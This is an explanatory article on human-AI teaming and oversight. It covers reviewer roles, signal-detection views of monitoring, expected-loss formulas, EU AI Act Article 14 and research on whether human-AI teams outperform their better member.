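# Human-AI teaming for managing risk: interfaces, alerts and visualisations

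## What human-AI teaming is and how it reduces risk

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, usually so that one can catch the other's mistakes. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program that marks suspicious regions, or a programmer approves or rejects the commands that a coding assistant proposes. In both cases the person checks the AI's output, so safety depends on how well people check.

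The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes how a team built a database of the measures that 13 policy and technical documents propose against the risks of AI. The team planned to leave much of the extraction to AI assistants, but partway through they noticed that the assistants had skipped some measures, merged several into one, and occasionally listed measures that the documents did not contain. The team then went back through the documents by hand and checked every entry in the database, which had 831 entries in its final version. A team member also read every category that the AI had proposed for a measure and either accepted or changed it.

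Of those mistakes, invented entries were much easier to find than skipped ones. A person can catch an invented entry by looking for it in the source, but can only find a skipped one by rereading the source, which is the work the researchers had hoped to hand over to the AI. They published no count of the mistakes, so nobody can tell what share the audit caught, or whether researchers and AI together did better than careful researchers would have done alone.

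Here, a *team* is a person and an AI system that work together to produce one answer or action. The *reviewer* is the person in the team who checks, corrects or approves what the AI produces. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Complementarity*, which some authors call synergy, means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, which is harder to achieve. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases, a diagnostic program in 90%, and the doctor with the program in 85%. This is augmentation but not complementarity, and on accuracy alone the hospital would do better to use the program without the doctor.

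When adding a doctor makes the results worse than the program's alone, she must have rejected some of its right answers. This is called *under-reliance*. The opposite, *over-reliance*, is following the AI when it is wrong. One common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. A person may act on a wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence in front of her, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Even without this bias, a reviewer who has no way to tell that an answer is wrong will follow it, and urging her to be more sceptical won't help much.

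### Three roles for the person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Its running example is a program that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A hospital could have a person work with this program in quite different ways, and a useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

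The radiologist may *decide with AI advice*. She looks at the scan and the program's marks, and writes the diagnosis herself. If she does nothing, the patient has no diagnosis.

She may instead *approve each action*. The program drafts the report, and the hospital sends it only after she agrees. If she does nothing, the work stops and a queue builds up, which pressures her to approve quickly. Coding agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools over several steps) often work this way.

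Or she may *monitor and intervene when needed*. The program sorts the scans by itself, and its results take effect unless she steps in, so an error goes through if her attention lapses.

One person can hold several roles at once. A radiologist who uses the program as an adviser may override a result and also report that the program keeps making the same mistake. The report matters because much of oversight looks across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which a developer or safety officer watches results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. They add compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. As the patients or scanners change, accuracy may decline too slowly to notice in any single scan, but systemic oversight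 can detect the decline over a month of scans.

### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, the person overseeing the system has to *monitor* it and *intervene*, because their presence alone does not reduce risk. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark. Intervening may mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone senior or withdrawing the system from use.

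Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong, among many outputs that are fine, and collects evidence until she has enough to justify acting. The cues must reach her in time; a confidence estimate shown only in another department's software does not help her. She must then notice them, which a crowded display or a short deadline can prevent. She must also interpret them correctly, which requires knowing the subject and how the system tends to fail.

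To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority to act (including technical permission), the skill to make the correction, and the willingness to take responsibility for it. A correction must also be available, take effect before the harm occurs, and require little enough effort that she can make it as often as needed.

The success rates for these requirements multiply. Suppose an error leaves a visible cue in 90% of cases. The reviewer notices 90% of those cues and correctly interprets 90% of the ones she notices. She has the authority and skill to act on 90% of those, and there is still time in 90% of the cases where she can act. She stops only 59% of the errors ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and she would stop none if any one of the rates were zero.

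*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a more philosophical version of the same idea, in which a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power over the system, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the system, its state and the effects of intervening), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last two conditions cover failures that better software won't fix on its own, such as a reviewer who is too tired to concentrate or more interested in clearing her queue than finding problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and research on how to organise work, adds that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the job motivating and satisfying.

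Neither framework specifies how much oversight is enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* concedes that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" remain vague, and that the same oversight might be effective in one setting and useless in another. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this showed that responsibility could become diffused between the two designated overseers. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but the exercise didn't test whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

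### The risk calculation

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*, use the EU AI Act's definition of risk: the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a system that handles many similar cases, one can turn this into an expected loss. In words, it is volume × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm, plus the cost of wrongful interventions and the cost of review. In symbols,

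$$L = N e m H + N(1-e) f W + N R$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $e$ the AI's error rate, $m$ the share of errors that the reviewer misses, and $H$ the average harm of a missed error. In the middle term, $f$ is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns and $W$ the harm of doing so. $R$ is the cost of reviewing one case.

People tend to forget the middle term. A reviewer can cause harm as well as prevent it, and Gipiškis and colleagues make the general point that some risk management measures are themselves sources of risk.

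Take an insurer whose AI settles 10,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them wrong. Each uncaught mistake costs €500 on average. Review costs €2 a claim. The reviewer also overturns 1% of the right decisions, at €100 each. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Uncaught errors | Wrongful interventions | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | €100,000 | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors | €90,000 | €9,800 | €20,000 | €119,800 |
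| Reviewer catches 80% of errors | €20,000 | €9,800 | €20,000 | €49,800 |

A reviewer who catches one in ten of the AI's errors leaves the insurer worse off than having no reviewer. Even if she worked for free and never overturned a correct decision, she would be worth as much as lowering the AI's error rate from 2% to 1.8%. She has to catch about 30% of the errors to cover her costs.

Even a high catch rate may save little money, because errors differ in size. Suppose that 190 of the month's 200 errors cost €100 each and the other ten cost €8,100 each, again €100,000 in total. A reviewer who catches 80% of the small errors and none of the large ones has caught 76% of all errors, far above the 30% that seemed to be enough. But she has saved only €15,200, about half of what her mistakes and her time cost. So $m$ and $H$ can't safely be averages over all errors. Anyone who uses the formula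 in practice should work it out separately for each kind of error and add up the results.

### Where the ideas come from

Research on dividing work between people and machines predates modern AI. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. According to the list, people were better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines were better at speed, routine repetition and computation. The natural way to use such a list is to assign each function to whichever does it better. However, machines are now also good at some of the human strengths on the list, especially pattern recognition. The list is also little help with the job of watching a machine do its part, which is in neither column. Lisanne Bainbridge examined this job in "Ironies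 of Automation" in 1983.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two ways of going wrong their standard names. *Misuse*, or over-reliance, is relying on automation when one shouldn't, which raises $m$ in the risk calculation, the share of errors missed. *Disuse*, or under-reliance, is neglecting automation when it would help, which raises $f$, the share of correct outputs overturned.

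John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can actually do. This rules out the goal of just getting users to trust the AI more. If reviewers simply become more trusting, $f$ falls but $m$ rises, and the reverse happens if they simply become more suspicious. To lower both, reviewers need help telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and much of the research on interfaces is about finding ways to do this.

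### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and border control, and systems that are part of products covered by EU safety rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

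The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse that output, and able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar control. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, such as by their faces), at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers double confirmation disproportionate.

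Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output. This is a modest demand, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer should catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing this duty on providers, because they find that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, for example, usually decides how many cases a reviewer must clear in an hour.

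None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that they will apply to the listed high-risk uses, such as biometrics, education and employment, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring tool that was on the market in 2026 without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as the tool's design did not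 change significantly.

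## How much a team can gain over its better member

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program each judge the same 100 scans without seeing the other's answer. One can then sort the scans by who was right (the numbers are invented):

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 10 |

The AI is right on 80 scans and the doctor on 75. They are both right or both wrong on 75 of the scans, so a team can gain or lose by choosing between their answers only on the other 25.

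Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong the *opportunity*, $\Omega$. Here it is 10%. The share in which the person is wrong and the AI is right is the *risk*, $R$, here 15%. (In the previous section $R$ stood for the cost of review. From here on it means risk.)

A team that chooses between the two answers does best if it picks a right answer whenever there is one. It then scores the AI's accuracy plus $\Omega$, or 90, which is 10 points above the AI, the better member. The doctor's accuracy plus $R$ gives the same maximum, so if she were the better member, the team could gain at most $R$. The most a team can gain over its better member is therefore the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

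Real teams choose imperfectly. Say the doctor's answer prevails in a share $s$ of the 10 cases where only she is right, and in a share $f$ of the 15 where only the AI is right. The team then scores

$$80 + 10s - 15f$$

or, in general, the AI's accuracy plus $s\Omega - fR$. (The $f$ in the risk calculation was a share of all the AI's right outputs. This one is a share of the 15 only.) With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$ the team scores 78.5, which is worse than the AI alone. If the doctor lowers $f$ to 0.2, it scores 83.

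The score of 78.5 is still higher than the doctor's own 75, so this is augmentation without complementarity. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found this kind of improvement using an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people could have improved just by always following the AI.

### Shared errors lower the ceiling

The perfect chooser fails only where both members are wrong. If the doctor stays at 75 and the AI at 80, the ceiling therefore depends entirely on how often their errors fall on the same scans:

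| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Opportunity | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 15 | 95 |
| 0.29 (the example above) | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| 0.87 (the maximum) | 20 | 0 | 80 |

In the last row, the doctor is wrong on every scan that the AI gets wrong, and on five more. She is as accurate as before, but she cannot correct any of the AI's errors.

On the safety tasks of Shi and colleagues, where the opportunity was about 13%, the errors of people and language models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two language models. This lower correlation is a reason to pair an AI with a person rather than with another AI.

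Patrick Hemmer and colleagues give two reasons why a person and a machine would fail on different cases, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) recount in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The first is that they have different information. A doctor can see that a patient looks exhausted, for example, which may not appear in the record that the program reads. The second is that they have different capabilities, so they process the same information differently. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites Hemmer and colleagues for some of the machine's limits, such as its training data and unusual cases that nobody anticipated.

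The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the person's advantage is information, a hospital could remove that advantage, and might want to, by giving the program the missing facts. Ferrario and colleagues object that the scheme is very general and doesn't explain how the two members' contributions become one decision.

### A model that combines two answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that combines two answers into one. People and image-recognition networks classified 4,800 images with various amounts of added noise. Both saw the same images, so any difference between them was one of capability. On some images, all six people were right with high confidence and at most one of five networks was right, while on others it was nearly the reverse.

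Each person gave one label and rated her confidence as low, medium or high, while the networks gave a probability for every label. To make these comparable, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label in the model. Scores are higher on average for the true label, but they are noisy, and the person's noise is correlated with the machine's, with correlation $\rho$. The person tends to pick the label with the highest score, and the score of the label she picks determines the confidence she reports.

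The model uses images with known answers to estimate how reliable each member's scores are, how ratings relate to scores, and how large $\rho$ is. For a new image, it infers the most probable label from both answers, so a confident "cat" from the person can outweigh a low-confidence "dog" from the machine.

If both members' scores are equally noisy, the strength of their combined evidence is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

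Here $a_H$ and $a_M$ measure how far the true label's score stands out for the person and the machine, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Accuracy rises with $r$. For two equally good members, the formula simplifies to one member's strength times $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. Steyvers and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at about 0.4 between a person and a machine, and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. The second member adds 20% to the strength of the evidence when $\rho$ is 0.4, but only 8% when it is 0.7.

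A lower correlation can't make up for a partner that is too weak. People combined with AlexNet, an early and less accurate network, did not always beat two people combined. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" only for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. In their model this is harder than beating the better single member, because adding a second member of the same kind also helps.

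The people in this experiment never had to decide whether to believe the machine, because the model combined their judgments with the machine's output. In most real teams, the person has to combine them and has no estimate of $\rho$.

### Knowing which of one's own answers are right

If the doctor in the 100-scan example sticks to her own answer in a fixed share $k$ of disagreements, regardless of who is right, then $s$ and $f$ both equal $k$ and the team scores $80 - 5k$, which is between 75 and 80. No general level of trust in the AI can therefore get the team above 80. To do that, she has to stick to her answer more often when she is right than when she is wrong, and by enough to make up for being the weaker member. The ratio $s/f$ must exceed $R/\Omega$, which is 1.5 here.

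She needs *discrimination*, the ability of a score (here, her confidence) to separate right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity when the score is a person's own confidence. She needs more of it as the AI improves. If a better program left an opportunity of 2% and a risk of 20%, she would have to be ten times as likely to insist on her answer when she was right as when she was wrong. Such imbalances are common. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), cases that only the AI got right far outnumbered cases that only the human got right on most datasets.

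Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that when the AI is the more accurate member, $s\Omega > fR$ is necessary and sufficient for complementarity, provided that the team keeps every answer on which both members agree. If the person is more accurate, the AI must instead be right more often than wrong in the disagreements where its answer prevails. The proof assumes nothing about how either member reaches an answer. The result is close to simple accounting, but a hospital can use it to decide what to count.

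They did the counting for seven clinical studies in which clinicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. The table follows from their published counts, with accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Person | AI | Team | Ceiling | $s$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Heart ECG | 59 | 70 | 66 | 80 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 93 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
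| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 95 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79 | 78 | 88 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Only the last three teams beat their better member. Campagner and colleagues blame the other four teams' failure on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less ready to correct it, but their counts suggest the opposite. In those four studies, the clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In the knee study, they wrongly overruled the AI 238 times and wrongly gave in to it 21 times. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have contributed to this under-reliance.

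The studies were not designed to test the theory. The AI was simulated in all four failures, and the impressive X-ray result comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

The counts also show that a team can exceed the ceiling. In the colorectal study, the clinicians ended up right in 245 of the 1,371 cases that they and the AI had both initially got wrong. A person who reconsiders a case can reject an answer that both members gave, but can also abandon a right one, as the clinicians did 173 times.

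### Counting the same evidence twice

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the benefit of AI advice to a person as the value of what it adds to her own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, she would do better without the AI, even when its advice is informative.

Their example is a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two, so the two flags together can justify treatment even though either alone is of little use.

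This holds only if the flags are based on separate evidence. If both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats them as independent will still put it at 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and work out its consequences for different degrees of overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

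When overlap is low, even a person who makes the mistake gains from the AI's help. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her perform worse and only a strong one helps. When overlap is high, working with the AI is never the best option, and she does better alone until the AI is good enough to work without her. In all three settings, a strong enough AI does better alone.

That last conclusion assumes that the person never learns. The model also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed, that loss is measured by squared error, and that the person knows exactly how reliable each source is but ignores what the sources share. Real users probably misjudge the reliabilities too, which could make the penalty larger or smaller.

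### What the impossibility results rule out

Several papers claim that complementarity is impossible under certain conditions. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) recounts a 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues, who assume that on each type of case the team's error rate lies between those of its two members. The team then can't beat its better member if that member is at least as good on every type of case, or if neither member's error rate varies from one type to another. Under either condition, there is no type of case on which the team would gain by switching to the other member.

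Ferrario himself proves that a team that chooses between its members' answers can never achieve complementarity, however good the answers are, because he compares the team with a perfect chooser rather than with its better member. In the example of the 100 scans, the team would have to beat 90 instead of 80, which by definition no chooser can do. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the team that scored 83.

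He extends the result to yes-or-no questions on which the team averages two probabilities, since the average is never closer to the truth than the better of the two. When the members estimate a quantity, the average can be closer than either estimate. For example, if the true value is 100 and the members say 90 and 106, their average is 98.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member if the correlation between their errors is above a certain threshold. They assume that each member's evidence follows bell curves of equal width. For two equally accurate members not far above chance, they put the threshold correlation at roughly the same value as the members' accuracy.

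There are reasons to doubt this claim. The threshold formula rises with accuracy, yet they explain it as meaning that near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors. Their formula for the best possible team can also exceed the highest accuracy achievable by choosing between the members' answers. If two members are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. Choosing between them can then give at most 96% accuracy, but the formula gives about 98%. The claim also fits poorly with Amin and colleagues' finding that a person who combined the evidence ideally would always achieve complementarity.

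Their data support the weaker claim that strongly correlated errors leave a team little to gain, whether or not there is a sharp cutoff. Among 4,000 pairs of a person and an image classifier, those with error correlation below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The size and cost of the gain

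Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so a team that scores 80.1 on the scans achieves it just as fully as one that scores 89. Ferrario and colleagues object that it doesn't reflect the size of the gain or the time, training and monitoring required. They describe a forensic examiner who compares recorded voices with the help of a speaker recognition tool. The two usually agree, so working together improves only slightly on the better of them. But every extra round of checking takes up her scarce time, needs documentation that will survive cross-examination, and delays other cases.

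Their reply is to keep complementarity but give it a smaller job. They draw on reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A record of complementarity is then one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, next to others such as validation studies, staff training and monitoring. Reliability comes in degrees, so a tiny gain at great expense counts for little. They also propose a measure of net gain:

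$$\Delta - \lambda c$$

where $\Delta$ is the better member's loss minus the team's, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept per unit of cost.

The team that scored 83 gains three right answers per 100 scans over its better member. If working together takes the doctor four minutes a scan, those three answers take 400 minutes, or over two hours each. A hospital that will spend at most one hour per extra right answer has a $\lambda$ of 1/60 per minute. Its net gain is $3 - 400/60 \approx -3.7$, so it should use the better member alone.

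This reply largely concedes the objection. The proposal rests mostly on the formula, which one could adopt without the epistemology. The formula also requires a value judgement, since two hospitals with identical data can choose different values of $\lambda$ and reach opposite conclusions. Ferrario and colleagues accept this and ask institutions to state and justify their choice of $\lambda$. They also advise regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement. No team can outperform an AI that makes no mistakes, but the team would still be reliable if the person simply followed the AI.

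## What experiments comparing people, AI and teams have found

To tell whether a team achieves complementarity, an experiment has to measure how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same task. Many experiments don't measure the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of experiments that measured all three.

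The researchers searched three databases for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. A paper qualified if it was in English, described an original experiment, reported numerical performance for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and gave enough detail to calculate how much participants' performance varied. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several kinds of team or several measures of performance.

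### How far teams fell short of their better member

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others error, quality or speed. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread among participants:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation across participants, and $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If teams average 78% accuracy, the better member averages 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then $g$ is about −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

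The same two-point loss would give a $g$ of −0.5 if the standard deviation of participants' scores were only 4 points. One therefore can't convert a pooled $g$ into a number of errors caught or missed, or use it as an input to the risk calculation.

The pooled results depend heavily on what one compares the team with:

| Team compared with | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
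| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

So the average team showed augmentation but not complementarity. It did much better than its worse member and slightly worse than its better one.

The second row of the table shows a small advantage for the team over AI alone, though the interval includes zero. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) reported that teams did not surpass AI systems working on their own. The third row shows a loss because it compares the team with whichever did better in each experiment, the person or the AI. That loss is easy to misread as a finding that teams do worse than AI.

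This baseline is also a little too strict. The higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited from luck, especially when the members perform similarly and the test is short. Some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. It is unclear how much of the −0.23 comes from this effect.

Results varied widely around the average. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons. Almost 98% of the variation in the results against the better member reflects real differences between the comparisons rather than sampling error. A hospital therefore can't conclude from the average that its own team will do worse than the better member. It would have to measure how well its staff perform alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well they perform together.

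Vaccaro and colleagues also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and found no sign of it in the comparison with the better member. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

### Whether the person or the AI is stronger

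The clearest pattern is that teams beat both members when the person was better alone (121 comparisons, $g$ = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (249 comparisons, $g$ = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. Two of them were spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds:

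| Task | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. Under this hypothesis, people who are poor at spotting fake reviews also can't tell which of their answers are wrong, so they overrule the AI when it is right.

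This is plausible, but two simpler things also differ between the tasks. One is the accuracy gap between person and AI, which is 18 points for hotel reviews and 8 for birds. A large gap makes complementarity difficult, whichever of the two is ahead. If their errors were independent, a participant judging reviews would have to be 2.2 times as likely to keep her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong as when she was wrong and the AI was right, just to match the AI's accuracy. To match her own accuracy working alone, a participant judging birds would only have to be 1.6 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right and she was wrong as when it was wrong and she was right.

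Who makes the final decision also matters. In more than 95% of the teams in the meta-analysis, the person decided after seeing the AI's output. On the bird task, where people were more accurate than the AI, someone who ignored the AI completely would score 81%, the same as the better member of the team. On hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate, they would score 55%, 18 points below the AI.

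Stubbornness can't explain the whole pattern, because the bird team scored nine points higher than people alone, so its members must have accepted the AI's help selectively. But stubbornness could explain much of the loss in the other group, and it fits the clinical studies of Campagner and colleagues, in which clinicians whose AI was stronger mostly kept their own answers. If stubbornness does explain that loss, giving the AI the final decision on such tasks might help more than training people to judge their own answers better. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations, because it compared different experiments and did not vary who decided.

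### Decisions and creation tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues also divided the tasks into decisions, where participants choose among options or give a number, and creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as text or an image. MIT Sloan gives classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients as examples of decisions.

On decision tasks, human-AI teams performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g$ = −0.27). On creation tasks, teams performed better than that baseline on average ($g$ = 0.19), but the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so these data don't establish a benefit from teaming. They do support the weaker claim that teams do better relative to the baseline on creation tasks than on decisions. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation.

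The researchers suggest that creation tasks divide naturally into parts. For example, a person can supply the idea for an illustration while the AI fills in the detail. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person picked one. This saved no work, and the person had to choose without knowing which answer was right.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an AI system's analysis of a patient and gave feedback on particular features, which the system then used to produce its assessment. The assessment was right in 93% of cases, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI without their feedback. In another, the AI classified the images on which it was expected to be more accurate than a person and passed the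 rest to a person. The team's accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

In the third experiment, an AI summarised posts and people edited its drafts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.8 for people writing the summaries themselves. Dividing a task helps only if each member gets the part it does better, and here the AI wrote the first draft even though people wrote better summaries. Across the three experiments, the average gain over the better member was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to conclude much from it.

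Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to the average. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might pay less attention to both. That conclusion seems too strong, because helpful and harmful kinds of explanation can cancel out in an average, and the effect may depend on what else people see.

### Learning when to trust the AI

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that this synergy may depend on whether people have a chance to learn. It re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no such chance. In the typical study, a participant attended one session, had no practice and judged 30 cases without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with this feedback.

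The comparison with the better member then looks like this:

| Condition | Comparisons | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(The last two rows are subsets of the first two.)

Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps only if people can find out whether the AI was right. A participant who reads "this review is fake because it never mentions the location" cannot tell whether that is a good reason, but she might be able to after seeing the correct answers for 50 reviews.

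The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The intervals for both estimates with feedback include zero, and the most interesting row is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. The researchers checked for this by adding each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded to the analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same each time. Differences that nobody recorded could still be responsible.

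Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case for pessimism. Participants who are new to an AI and never see the correct answers can't know how far to trust it, while a radiologist who has used the same program for two years may be better able to judge. But Berger and colleagues point out that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, and a reviewer whose mistakes are discovered months later, or never, is in much the same position as those participants.

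### Results with generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. Of the 370 comparisons, 107 used a simple statistical model and 65 more used a "Wizard of Oz" setup, in which experimenters simulate the AI. The results may therefore not apply to today's AI.

The yearly figures once gave some reason for optimism. When teams were compared with their better member working alone, $g$ was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears in the last two years alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress.

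Another possible explanation is that the later experiments used tasks on which the AI was not so far ahead of people. In the paper's own figures, the team's advantage over people alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022 (0.64 and 0.58), but its advantage over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. The AI therefore did worse relative to people in the later experiments.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of studies. They pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever member did better alone ($g$ = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). When outlying experiments were removed, the shortfall against the better member shrank to $g$ = −0.20.

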